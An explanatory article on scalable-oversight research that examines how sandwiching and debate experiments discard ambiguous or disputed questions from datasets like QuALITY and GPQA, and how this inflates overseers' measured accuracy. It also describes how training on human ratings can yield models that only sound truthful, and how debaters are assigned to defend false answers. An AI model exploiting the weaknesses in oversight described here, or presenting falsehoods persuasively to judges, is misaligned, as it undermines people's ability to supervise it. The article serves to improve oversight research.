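# Over-cleaning in sandwiching experiments: what is lost when ambiguous and hard-to-grade questions are removed

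## What is a sandwiching experiment, and what does it mean to over-clean one?

A sandwiching experiment tests whether people without expertise can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. These people, called overseers or judges, question the system or read its arguments and then choose an answer. Researchers then use experts or a list of correct answers (the answer key) to check how often they chose well. The design is part of research on scalable oversight, which aims to supervise models reliably even when they have knowledge or skills their supervisors lack.

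Researchers can over-clean a sandwiching experiment when they select its questions. To get an answer key they can trust, they discard questions that are ambiguous, disputed or hard to grade. The remaining questions may be the ones on which the truth is easiest to reach, which would make the overseers look better than they would be in practice.

Sandwiching experiments are needed because of how developers train language models. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training produces a model that sounds truthful but may not be. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does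 not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, let alone how to improve it.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) explain why progress on this problem is hard to measure. Researchers want oversight methods for problems that have no other source of truth, because where one exists they can train a model on it directly. But without a source of truth, nobody can check whether the method gave the right answer. Their solution was to start in domains where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. The method succeeds if the judge reaches the experimenters' answer.

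Every experiment of this type therefore measures oversight on questions with known answers to learn about questions without them. Irving and Askell acknowledged this compromise. Two of their requirements for a good task were that the true answer be known ("not too hard") and that false answers be plausible ("not too easy"), and they noted that these requirements are in tension. For debates between specialists, they suggested choosing a question whose answer is agreed on by the two debaters or across their field. They said this gives only approximate truth, but is good enough for an informative experiment.

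### Cotra's proposal and the three roles

The term "sandwiching" comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a 2021 post by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra started with the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness and could plausibly have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it continued a piece of text much as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people who understand less about medicine than the model could get its best advice out of it, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

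She suggested placing the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable, and looking for a procedure that lets the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. For instance, people who cannot program might try to match software engineers, or people who speak one language might try to match bilinguals. In the discussion under the post, she agreed with a reader who insisted that the experts stay out of the training process entirely. Another reader proposed an easy way to obtain non-experts, which much of the later work uses: take people who could do the task and give them too little time, or keep relevant facts from them.

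Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experimental design with three roles:

- The non-expert participants understand the task and mean well, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge. Without help they can neither do the task reliably nor check the model's work.
- The model has most or all of the necessary skill and knowledge, but it does not reliably apply them to the task.
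- The expert evaluators have everything they need to judge the model's work. Their judgement marks the best supervision available, and the experimenters use it only as a reference.

In the medical case, the non-experts are people with no clinical training who must get a language model to give only appropriate advice. They are not allowed to consult clinicians or medical textbooks. They might ask the model about the same problem in many ways and accept only advice that stays the same and rests on consistent evidence. Once they are satisfied, the clinicians review the result. Bowman and colleagues call the non-experts' attempts the inner loop and the repeated cycle of expert review and redesign the outer loop. The goal is a method that lets the inner loop succeed the first time, without expert review to correct it.

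Michael argues in the talk that if a method lifts non-experts to the level of experts, that is evidence that the same method would lift experts to reliable judgement beyond their own level. This extrapolation makes the design informative, but it is only as good as the similarity between the questions non-experts face in the experiment and the questions experts would face beyond their own level. Michael describes sandwiching as the dominant paradigm for evaluating oversight, and it is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same three roles to software planning, where the non-expert is a user who can neither fully specify what they want nor verify what the model produces.

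### An answer key in place of experts

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the full design in two ways, both of which they expected later researchers to undo. First, they kept the model static, so participants could talk to it but could not retrain it. The second relaxation, "Labels in Place of Experts", matters more here. When a task such as multiple-choice question answering already has a labelled test set, the experimenters can leave the experts out and score participants against the labels. The team used exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and reading-comprehension questions about long texts from the QuALITY dataset, and found that people with an AI assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone.

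Replacing an expert evaluator with a label, which is one fixed answer, removes options the expert had. A clinician reviewing a piece of advice can accept two different recommendations as defensible, give partial credit, or object that the question leaves out the patient's age. The usual measure, judge accuracy, is the share of questions on which the judge's choice matches the label, so it counts defects in the labels as mistakes by the judge. If the labels are wrong on 5 questions in 100, a judge who answers every question correctly scores 95%.

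Experts fall short of a perfect score. Bowman and colleagues quote published estimates of expert performance of 90% on MMLU, a hypothesised figure for a committee of experts, and 93.5% on QuALITY. These figures alone don't show whether the experts were wrong or the answer key was wrong. A researcher who wants a clean measurement therefore has good reason to remove questions with doubtful keys, and using an answer key at all creates this pressure to filter.

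That decision also moved the experiments away from the tasks Cotra had in mind. She wanted to practise on what she called fuzzy tasks, which have no simple rule or hard-coded signal to show the model whether it has done well. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Success on a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, whereas a fuzzy task has unclear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about those on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a set of safety tests reveals about a more advanced model. An answer key that depends on expert agreement will mostly cover crisp tasks, but the need for better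 oversight is greatest on the fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. Bowman and colleagues' first reason for caution about their own study was that they had confined themselves to the "relatively unrealistic setting of unambiguous multiple-choice questions".

### Debate and consultancy

Many sandwiching experiments test debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a zero-sum game between two AI agents. Both agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will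 not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to weigh every consideration about both places, because each agent attacks the weakest point in the other's case.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. The judge in the analogy is a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. A judge that checks a single proposed answer can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once supplied. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is far larger. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, and it assumes that the argument eventually reaches a statement the judge can assess correctly. Irving and Askell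 made this assumption a condition of their experiments. The judge must be able to check some facts, since nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw. A debate may never reach a statement the judge can assess when specialists disagree because no decisive fact is available.

Researchers most often compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, the judge talks to a single expert, the consultant, who argues for one assigned answer that is right half the time. They designed it as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a person deals with one knowledgeable source that may be misleading them. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%, the same as one who guesses. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a variant called open consultancy, in which the model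 picks the side it argues for, so a judge who always defers scores whatever the model would have scored alone. This variant is closer to ordinary chatbot use. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy of sorts.

In debate experiments with assigned sides, the experimenters use the answer key twice, first to assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, and later to score the judge. If the key is wrong, the debater with the supposedly correct answer has to defend a falsehood, and a judge who rejects it is marked wrong. On a question that specialists dispute, it makes little sense to call one debater honest and the other dishonest.

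### Over-cleaning and four kinds of troublesome question

A clarity filter discards questions that experts disagree on, call ambiguous or cannot readily grade. Experimenters often combine it with a difficulty filter, which discards questions that people without the needed knowledge or time answer too easily. Over-cleaning means applying the clarity filter so strictly that accuracy on the remaining questions no longer represents accuracy on the target questions, those on which researchers intend to use the oversight method in practice. "Over-cleaning" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term.

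Whether a team has over-cleaned its questions depends on which ones it removed and what the experiment is meant to test, so the retention rate (the share of candidate questions that survive the filters) is not enough to diagnose it. A team that threw away half its questions because of a random formatting fault would still have a fair sample, while a team that threw away a tenth might lose every question on which specialists differ. A filter that does no harm to a test of arithmetic tutoring could ruin a test of medical advice. The four cases below, illustrated with invented examples, differ in what was wrong with the discarded questions.

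In the simplest case, the answer key is wrong, as when a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy and the key lists vitamin D. Removing the question repairs the test without losing any information about oversight. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), a paper on flawed benchmark questions, cites Northcutt and colleagues, who found label errors across ten popular benchmarks and showed that even a small fraction of them can substantially distort the ranking of models. Correcting the key is better than deleting the question, because people who write keys may make more mistakes on hard questions, in which case deletion would remove a disproportionate number of hard ones.

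Whether removing an ambiguous question loses anything depends on where the ambiguity comes from. Suppose the question is "Can I drink while taking these tablets?" The answer key has "no" because its author was thinking of alcohol, but a pharmacist answers "yes", thinking the patient wants to swallow them with water. If the ambiguity is an exam-writer's mistake, removing the question loses nothing. But patients do ask questions like this, and a model can give a confident answer to the wrong reading. When the target questions come from real users, the overseer's job includes noticing that a question has two meanings, and a test without ambiguous questions doesn't measure that skill.

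Competent experts dispute the answers to some questions. Two specialists with the same records may disagree about whether a 72-year-old man with no symptoms should be screened for prostate cancer, because one puts more weight on finding a tumour early and the other on the harm of needless treatment. There is a fair case for removing such a question, since accuracy can't be measured if no answer is correct, and an answer key that sides with one specialist adds noise. But removing it changes the scope of the test. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to remain even after ideal reflection, and they count an AI system as aligned in these cases if it recognises what it does not know and acts accordingly. An overseer should be able to catch a model that presents one side of an unresolved dispute as settled. A commenter on Cotra's post raised a broader form of this worry, saying that people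 hardly disagree about the standards for judging medical advice and that sandwiching on such a topic would miss the harder ethical questions.

Finally, a question may have an answer that takes a lot of time or expertise to establish. A large enough trial could show which of two blood-pressure drugs prevents more strokes over ten years in patients above eighty, but a team assembling a test set cannot wait for it. Other questions span more fields than any one specialist knows. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks of this sort, for which correct labels are scarce although specialists can often rule out a wrong answer. Removing questions whose answers are hard to establish comes closest to defeating the purpose of the experiment. In its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assumes that a model's outputs have a true quality that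 people could in theory know, even if they cannot discern it immediately, and these questions fit that description. It is less certain how much removing them makes overseers look better than they are, because some answers are hard to find but easy to confirm once a capable model has pointed to the evidence, and a judge might do well on those.

Standard accounts of benchmark quality do not draw all of these distinctions. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong sorts problematic questions into ambiguous ones, ones with an incorrect key, and ones with a grading issue, as when a grader marks "4.00" wrong because the key has "4". All three are defects to fix. Disputed questions and ones that take a lot of work to grade have no category of their own, although a vote among experts will flag them too. Suppose five doctors answer each question independently. If the key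 is wrong, the doctors will usually agree with one another but not with the key. They can split three to two over any of the other kinds, whether the question is ambiguous, disputed or a lot of work to grade, and someone has to ask them for their reasons to tell which it is.

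## Which questions do researchers discard, and why?

Many debate experiments take their questions from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Its makers removed the questions readers found unclear, and debate researchers then applied stricter rules to the rest. The science benchmark GPQA went through a similar selection, with experts instead of ordinary readers.

### How readers vetted the QuALITY questions

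For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. The writers read texts of up to 6,000 words, mainly science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg. For each text, two writers each wrote ten questions with four answer options. Two groups of paid readers then tested the questions.

One group of readers had a time limit. They saw the question and the options, then had the text for 40 seconds, long enough to skim it or search for a keyword, and then had 5 more seconds to choose. Five of these readers attempted each question. If most of them got it wrong and the readers without a time limit got it right, the question went into a subset called HARD, and its writer earned a bonus.

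The other group read the whole text with no time limit and answered all 20 questions about it. Three of these readers answered each training question, and five answered each development and test question. After each answer, they reported whether the question was answerable and unambiguous, how much of the text a person needed to answer it, and which wrong option was most tempting.

Pang and colleagues set the answer key by majority vote. They kept a question if more than half of the votes went to one answer and most untimed readers called the question answerable and unambiguous. They kept 6,737 of 7,620 questions (88.4%), and about half of those (3,360) belong to the HARD subset.

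This is a mild clarity filter, since a question can survive an objection from one reader in three. Readers could object that two or more options were equally correct, or that the question was unclear or unrelated to the text. The first objection may point to a real dispute between careful readers, while the second usually points to bad writing, but both counted as the same "no", so anyone who later filters on these ratings cannot separate them. Readers also earned 50 cents for each question on which both their answer and their verdict on its clarity matched the majority. Someone who noticed a second defensible reading, and guessed that the others would miss it, lost money by mentioning it. The ratings may therefore understate how many questions were open to argument.

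Individual readers were also less likely to call a question clear if it was HARD (92.8%) than if it was easy (95.1%). *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which tests language models on British public-health guidance, suggests why. Its annotators found that deciding when a challenging wrong option becomes an equally valid answer is subjective. Writers who earn a bonus for misleading hurried readers will sometimes write a "wrong" option that a careful reader can defend, so a filter for unclear questions removes a larger share of the hard ones.

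### Stricter rules for debates

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested whether judges who had not read a story could correctly answer questions about it by following a debate between two language models that had. They wanted questions that were difficult enough to produce a real debate but had clear answers. They used only the Gutenberg stories, so that real-world knowledge would not help the judges. They kept a question only if it met five conditions. Michael and colleagues, whose main debaters were people, had used similar conditions a year earlier.

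| Condition | Type of filter | Pang and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untimed readers who chose the answer in the key | Clarity | More than half | All | All |
| Untimed readers who called the question answerable and unambiguous | Clarity | More than half | All | More than half (from QuALITY) |
| Writer's own answer matches the key | Clarity | Not needed | Needed | Not among the stated rules |
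| Timed readers who chose the answer in the key | Difficulty | Any number | Fewer than half | Fewer than half |
| Amount of text needed to answer | Difficulty | Any amount | Average rating of at least 1.5 | More than a sentence or two |

Requiring every untimed reader to be correct removes questions with errors in the answer key, but it also removes questions that a careful person with the whole text can get wrong. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of the finished dataset to new untimed readers, the majority answer matched the key on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the HARD ones. Some of the mismatches must come from faulty keys and others from honest mistakes on difficult questions.

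Requiring every reader to call a question clear is stricter still. If five readers objected independently, at the rates Pang and colleagues report, this rule would keep 78% of the easy questions and 69% of the HARD ones. The real losses are smaller because readers tend to object to the same bad questions, but the calculation shows how a two-point gap between individual ratings can widen under a strict rule.

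The context rating is a weak filter. Readers chose from four levels, from a sentence or two of the text up to most or all of it. If the levels count as 1 to 4, a question passes with ratings of 1, 2 and 2. Readers also barely agreed on these ratings. Pang and colleagues found a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. A rule based on such ratings removes questions partly at random, which does little harm to the sample but also does little to make it more difficult.

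Both debate teams then reduced each question to two options, the answer in the key and the best distractor. For their experiments with human judges, Khan and colleagues also read every question themselves and dropped those that made no sense with two options, such as questions with "all of the above" as an answer.

Khan and colleagues don't report how many questions each condition removed, but their figures give a lower bound on the share that met all the conditions. For language-model judges, they used 400 questions from the training set and 291 from the development set, with no more than five per story. According to Pang and colleagues, those sets contain 1,056 and 873 HARD questions about Gutenberg stories. So at least 38% and 33% of the HARD questions met all the conditions, and probably more did, since the limit of five per story may have excluded some that passed. The 200 questions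 available for human judges are even weaker evidence of how strict the conditions were. The team allowed only one question per story, because a judge who has seen one already knows something about the next, and the two sets have 204 Gutenberg stories between them, so at most 204 questions could have been used.

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the filter was stricter for some questions than for others. They drew 59% of their questions from the training set, where three untimed readers answered each question, and 41% from the development set, where five did. If one careful reader in five would favour the other answer to a question, three readers will all choose the answer marked correct 51% of the time, but five will do so only 33% of the time. A disputable question was therefore more likely to be included if it came from the training set.

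Neither version produced a perfectly clean set. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the answer in the key was correct. The debaters called 10% of the questions completely arguable and chose or leaned towards "incorrect" for another 3%. Debaters spend far longer on a question than a reader who has twenty to answer, and one of them is trying to make a case for the other answer, so they may find ambiguities that were missed by readers who all agreed.

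Other experiments on QuALITY filtered questions differently. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used a draft of the dataset and discarded questions that lacked a convincing wrong answer. A wrong answer counted as convincing if at least three of five timed readers chose it, or if more than half of the untimed readers named it the best distractor. This difficulty filter left writers with an average of 13.3 of about 20 questions per text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) instead sampled 128 questions for each of nine tasks and paired the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, which will often be less tempting than the best distractor. Judge accuracies from these studies therefore come from different selections of questions, even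 where the dataset has the same name.

### Experts as the filter in GPQA

Short stories test whether a judge can do without a text. To test whether a judge can do without years of training, researchers often use GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises how it was built. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. Other specialists, who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field, then tried to answer them, as did highly skilled people from outside the field. The outsiders had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

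The outsiders were right 34% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The specialists were right 65% of the time, or 74% after an adjustment for problems they identified in retrospect. Even after that adjustment, the specialists disagreed with the answer key on about a quarter of their answers.

Diamond, the part of GPQA that most evaluations use, leaves those disagreements out. It keeps a question only if two independent specialists both answered correctly and most of the outsiders answered incorrectly. This rule filters for both clarity and difficulty, and it leaves 198 of the 448 questions (44%). *Sanity Checks* describes Diamond as the hardest subset, which is true for outsiders. For specialists, the rule selects easier questions, because it removes every question that either specialist got wrong. Some of those questions had wrong answer keys or unclear wording, and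 others may have been too difficult for a qualified person to get right.

### What a good question needs

The filters follow closely from a list of criteria that Irving and Askell drew up in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, before anyone had run a large debate experiment. The task should have:

1. true answers that the experimenters know;
2. false answers that are plausible;
3. debaters who know more than the judge;
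4. a full argument for the answer that is too long to fit in the debate;
5. some facts that the judge can check;
6. no "tells", such as a liar's tone of voice or longer pauses;
7. enough questions, judges and debaters for statistically significant results;
8. optionally, a link to known human biases;
9. ideally, a resemblance to the real tasks on which people would want to use AI.

Clarity filters are meant to ensure that questions have known answers, and difficulty filters that the false answers are plausible. The context rule is meant to exclude questions that one quotation would settle. Irving and Askell list realism last and qualify it with "ideally". They expected researchers to begin with synthetic tasks and move towards realistic ones over time, which was sensible advice for a new field. But realism is the criterion that would stop a team from over-cleaning, and no filter in QuALITY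 or GPQA enforces it.

Plausible false answers matter in practice, as Khan and colleagues found. On benchmarks such as MMLU, a model assigned a wrong answer often could not argue for it persuasively, and it conceded or pointed out the flaw in its own argument. The judge then scored well without overseeing anything. QuALITY avoids much of this problem because a long story usually contains a quotation that appears to support the best distractor. The team also tried GPQA and found, anecdotally, that the debaters lacked the knowledge to argue well. They recommended QuALITY for these reasons, and this choice of dataset filtered out questions whose wrong answer could not be defended and questions beyond the debaters' ability.

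### Why filter at all

The simplest argument for a clarity filter is that wrong labels distort the score. Let *a* be the judge's true accuracy and *e* the share of questions with a wrong label. With two answer options, the judge matches the key by being right where the key is right, or by being wrong where the key is wrong. If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the key's, measured accuracy is

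(1 − *e*)*a* + *e*(1 − *a*) = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

When *e* is 10%, a judge who is right 90% of the time appears to be right only 82% of the time. The gap between two methods is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, so here it shrinks by a fifth. Methods with true accuracies of 90% and 80% would score 82% and 74%. Scores nearer to 50% also vary more by chance, so a team would need about twice as many questions to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence. This is a serious expense when people do the judging, and Khan and colleagues paid for over a thousand hours of it.

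*Lie to Me* (2026), a study of whether models' written reasoning is honest about what influenced them, treats label errors as less of a problem. It argues that the noise from these errors is constant because all twelve of its models face the same questions, so relative comparisons are unaffected. By the formula above, the models' ranking does stay the same as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, but the size of the differences between models changes.

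A filter helps more when the original labels contain more errors. In QuALITY, the writer's answer and the majority's answer differ on 274 of the 7,620 questions, or 3.6%. If the majority were always right and a team scored a two-option test against the writers' answers, a true accuracy of 90% would be measured as about 87%. Those three points are worth recovering, but a majority vote already recovers most of them, and the formula gives no reason to require unanimity. A team with a good estimate of *e* could also solve the formula for *a* and correct the score without discarding any questions.

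The formula also assumes that each question has a true answer, which the key either matches or misses. Ambiguous and disputed questions may have no true answer, so the reason for filtering them is different. Khan and colleagues recommend selecting questions that readers rated as answerable, to guard against "debates on unresolvable topics". If the story supports both options equally, the better debater wins, and researchers can't learn from the result whether debate favours the truth.

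Michael and colleagues told their judges to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. They report that debates about flawed questions therefore turned into debates about what the writer had in mind and what mistakes a writer might make. When a person asks an AI system an ambiguous question, the right reading depends instead on that person's situation and reasons for asking, which the debaters would have to know or find out. An ambiguous question in a QuALITY experiment would therefore not test the skill that an overseer needs, which is a good reason to remove it.

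Researchers can sometimes change the procedure instead of removing a question. Irving and Askell tried an informal debate about whether two classes of computational problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. The lay judge misunderstood the question and therefore sided with the liar. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, and so never corrected it. A clarity filter might well have discarded this question. Irving and Askell instead let a judge ask questions throughout their second debate.

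### Accepting the loss of clear questions

Research teams rarely say how many good questions they would discard to remove one bad one. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) are an exception, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They faced the same problem with ambiguity, though they were not studying oversight by non-experts. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river lies south of a certain place and then the reverse, and looked for models that gave the same answer to both. A model could do this without faulty reasoning if a question had two reasonable readings.

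The researchers used a language model to filter the questions. It first labelled each question clear or ambiguous on its own, given the relevant facts. It then compared each clear question with its reversed form and checked that giving the same answer to both would be a contradiction. The team refined the instructions over five rounds. To test the filter, one author labelled several hundred questions without seeing its labels, marking a question as ambiguous whenever in doubt.

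In a test sample of 400 new questions, the filter caught 45 of the 56 that the author considered ambiguous, or 80%. But it also flagged 73 questions that the author considered clear, so most of its 118 flags were wrong. The author judged about 2% of the question pairs that passed the filter to be ambiguous. Arcuschin and colleagues say they accept this trade-off because removing a clear question by mistake only reduces coverage, while leaving in an ambiguous one could contaminate the result.

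Their reasoning suits their purpose, which was to show that unfaithful reasoning occurs on ordinary questions. One solid case is enough to show that, whatever the clear questions they lost would have shown. A sandwiching experiment instead estimates how accurate overseers are on a wider set of questions, so losing clear questions is harmless only if they are as easy to oversee as those that remain. The QuALITY ratings give some reason to doubt that they are, since readers found the HARD questions unclear more often than the easy ones.

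### Hard to find, easy to check

Together, the two filters keep questions that people without the text, time or training mostly get wrong, but that people who have what they need agree on. The answers to these questions are hard to find but easy to check.

A question that untimed readers agreed on may still be hard for a debate judge, because the readers had the whole story and the judge sees only the quotations that the debaters choose. But the evidence is usually short. On the HARD questions, readers rated the necessary context as a sentence or two about 19% of the time, and as a long paragraph or two another 55% of the time. A debater who knows the story can often point the judge to the right place.

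Two criminologists with all the data might still disagree about whether a city's new policing policy reduced burglaries, because they make different assumptions about what would have happened without the policy. An outsider would find the question hard to answer, so it passes the difficulty filter, but it fails the clarity filter no matter how important it is. In the complexity analogy behind debate, the questions that pass both filters resemble problems in NP, but debate is supposed to help judges decide problems beyond that class.

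## How does discarding them raise the overseers' measured accuracy?

Discarding questions raises a judge's score if the judge would have done worse on the discarded questions than on the ones that remain. Suppose a team keeps a share *r* of its candidate questions. Let *K* be the judge's accuracy on the questions it keeps, and *D* the accuracy the judge would have had on the rest. Accuracy on all the candidates is the weighted average

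*rK* + (1 − *r*)*D*.

The team reports *K*, which is too high by

*K* − [*rK* + (1 − *r*)*D*] = (1 − *r*)(*K* − *D*).

The inflation is therefore the share of questions discarded, multiplied by the gap in accuracy between the kept and the discarded questions. QuALITY discarded 11.6% of its questions, so a gap of 20 points would have added 2.3 points to a judge's score. GPQA Diamond leaves out 56% of GPQA, so the same gap would add 11 points.

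*r* is easy to count, but *D* is usually unknown because teams rarely score a judge on the questions they discard. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests how language models assign responsibility and blame, describes its filter unusually carefully. The researchers removed 1,161 of 8,800 questions (13%) because two experts had labeled them differently. They then compared the question set before and after filtering, and found that its broad composition was similar but the label frequencies had changed. Such a comparison can show that a filter has removed most of one topic, but it can't measure *D*, because questions without an agreed label have nothing to score an answer against.

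The formula also starts from the candidate questions. People who write test questions tend to choose ones they can settle, so contestable questions may already be scarce before filtering. If so, the gap between the reported score and accuracy on the target questions is larger than the formula gives.

### Why experts and judges struggle with the same questions

Short, decisive evidence makes experts agree and lets a non-expert see which side is right. Suppose two advisers disagree about whether a drug trial admitted pregnant women. One line in the protocol's list of who could not take part answers the question. Specialists who read that line will agree, and a judge with no medical training can read it too. Now suppose the advisers disagree about whether the trial's results apply to pregnant women. Specialists would have to weigh how pregnancy changes the body's handling of the drug against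 what happened with similar drugs. They may well disagree, and the judge has no single line to check. A clarity filter keeps the question about the protocol and discards the one on which the judge needs more help.

Some evidence settles a question only for people trained to read it. Radiologists may all see the same hairline fracture on an X-ray where the patient sees grey smudges. A question about the fracture passes the clarity filter but is still hard for a lay judge. The more of these questions a test contains, the smaller the gap between *K* and *D* is likely to be.

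### What a unanimity rule does to the score

An invented example shows the size of the effect under a strict rule. Every question has two options, one of which is correct. Half the questions are clear, and each expert answers these correctly 95% of the time, while the judge, after hearing a debate, does so 90% of the time. The other half are contestable, and on these each expert is right 70% of the time and the judge 65%. The judge's accuracy on all the questions is the average of 90% and 65%, which is 77.5%.

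The team now asks three experts to answer each question independently and keeps it only if all three give the true answer. A clear question passes with probability 0.95³, about 86%, and a contestable one with probability 0.70³, about 34%. This raises the share of clear questions from half of the candidates to 71% of the test, and the judge scores about 83%. If the team asks five experts instead of three, the score rises to about 86%.

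| Rule | Clear questions kept | Contestable questions kept | All questions kept | Clear share of the test | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 77.5% |
| Three unanimous experts | 86% | 34% | 60% | 71% | 82.9% |
| Five unanimous experts | 77% | 17% | 47% | 82% | 85.5% |

The score rises only because the mixture of questions has changed, since the judge is no better at either type than before. The three-expert rule discards 40% of the questions, on which the judge would have scored 69.5%, so the formula gives the same increase of 0.40 × (82.9 − 69.5) = 5.4 points. More experts would push the score towards 90%, the judge's accuracy on clear questions, but the number of questions left in the test would fall towards zero.

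The judge's accuracy on the target questions is 70% if four in five of them are contestable. A team that reports 83% then overstates that accuracy by 13 points, more than twice the inflation measured against the candidates.

The example assumes that experts make their mistakes independently, but real experts have read the same textbooks and may make the same mistakes. If all three always gave the same answer, consulting them would be the same as consulting one, and the judge would score 79%. The example also assumes that the team knows the true answers, but in practice it often uses the experts' shared answer as the key. Three experts will agree on the wrong answer to 2.7% of the contestable questions, so about 7% of the contestable questions that pass will have a wrong key. This lowers the judge's score by about a point if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the experts', but if they all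 share a misconception, the judge's wrong answer is marked correct.

Filtering can also make a judge look worse beside the experts. The experts who did the filtering score 100% on the remaining questions by construction, 17 points above the judge. A new expert would score only 88%, 5 points above the judge.

### When the score stays the same or falls

Discarding questions does not inflate measured accuracy when *K* and *D* are equal. They would be equal if a formatting fault removed questions at random, or if a debater were so good at finding decisive evidence that the judge did as well on contestable questions as on clear ones. In general, the inflation equals the covariance between whether a question is kept and whether the judge gets it right, divided by *r*, so it is zero when the two are uncorrelated.

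Filtering can also raise scores by removing wrong labels, which lower a good judge's score. A team therefore can't tell from the rise alone whether filtering has corrected the test or made it easier.

Difficulty filters lower the score because they remove questions on which the judge would have done well. Suppose the example had a third group, as large as each of the other two, of trivial questions that the judge gets right 99% of the time. Accuracy on the whole pool would then be 85%. Removing the trivial questions lowers it to 77.5%, and the three-expert rule then raises it to 83%. The final score is only two points below the original, even though both filters changed the test a great deal. But if the trivial questions were never among the target questions, since nobody needs a debate to answer them, the correct baseline is 77.5% and the score is still inflated by the full 5.4 points.

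Ordinary benchmarks contain many easy questions. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) used seven open models to identify them, and classed as easy 64.4% of ARC, a set of school science questions, and 27.6% of CommonsenseQA. A model that answers 90% of ARC correctly, including 99% of the easy questions, would get only about 74% of the others right. A difficulty filter can therefore lower a score by more than the clarity filters in the example raised it, so a low score on a test that has been through both filters is not evidence that the clarity filter was harmless.

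### What accuracy means when no answer is settled

Every contestable question in the example had a true answer. That assumption is reasonable for a question that a large enough trial would settle. The judge is right or wrong about it today, even if nobody can yet say which, so *D* is a definite number that the team can't measure.

Other questions may have no single answer for the judge to match. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that when a language model and a person label a political text differently, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and the coding rules may allow both readings. Where both readings are defensible, *D* and the accuracy on all the candidates are undefined, so there is no number of points by which the filter inflated the score. The filter has narrowed what the test covers, and the mistake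 is to present the result as if it covered the wider subject.

Researchers can still measure agreement. In the worked example, the judge gives the same answer as a randomly chosen expert on 86% of the clear questions and 56% of the contestable ones. Two experts would agree with each other on only 58% of the contestable questions, so the judge is almost as close to the experts as they are to one another, even though 56% looks barely better than guessing. A low score on contestable questions can therefore come from the judge's mistakes or from disagreement among the experts, and a useful study reports how well people score by the same standard.

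### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers can sometimes measure *D*, because a costly or invasive examination may show who had a disease even when the symptoms left doctors unsure. They describe a test's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without it who test negative.

Both figures depend on which patients are tested. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, credit this observation to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned in 1978 that studies with too narrow a range of patients might misrepresent how a test performs in practice, a distortion that became known as spectrum bias. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic, where the women are either definitely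 pregnant or, if they came as friends, very probably not. Outside the clinic, some women are in the first days of a pregnancy, when it is hardest to detect.

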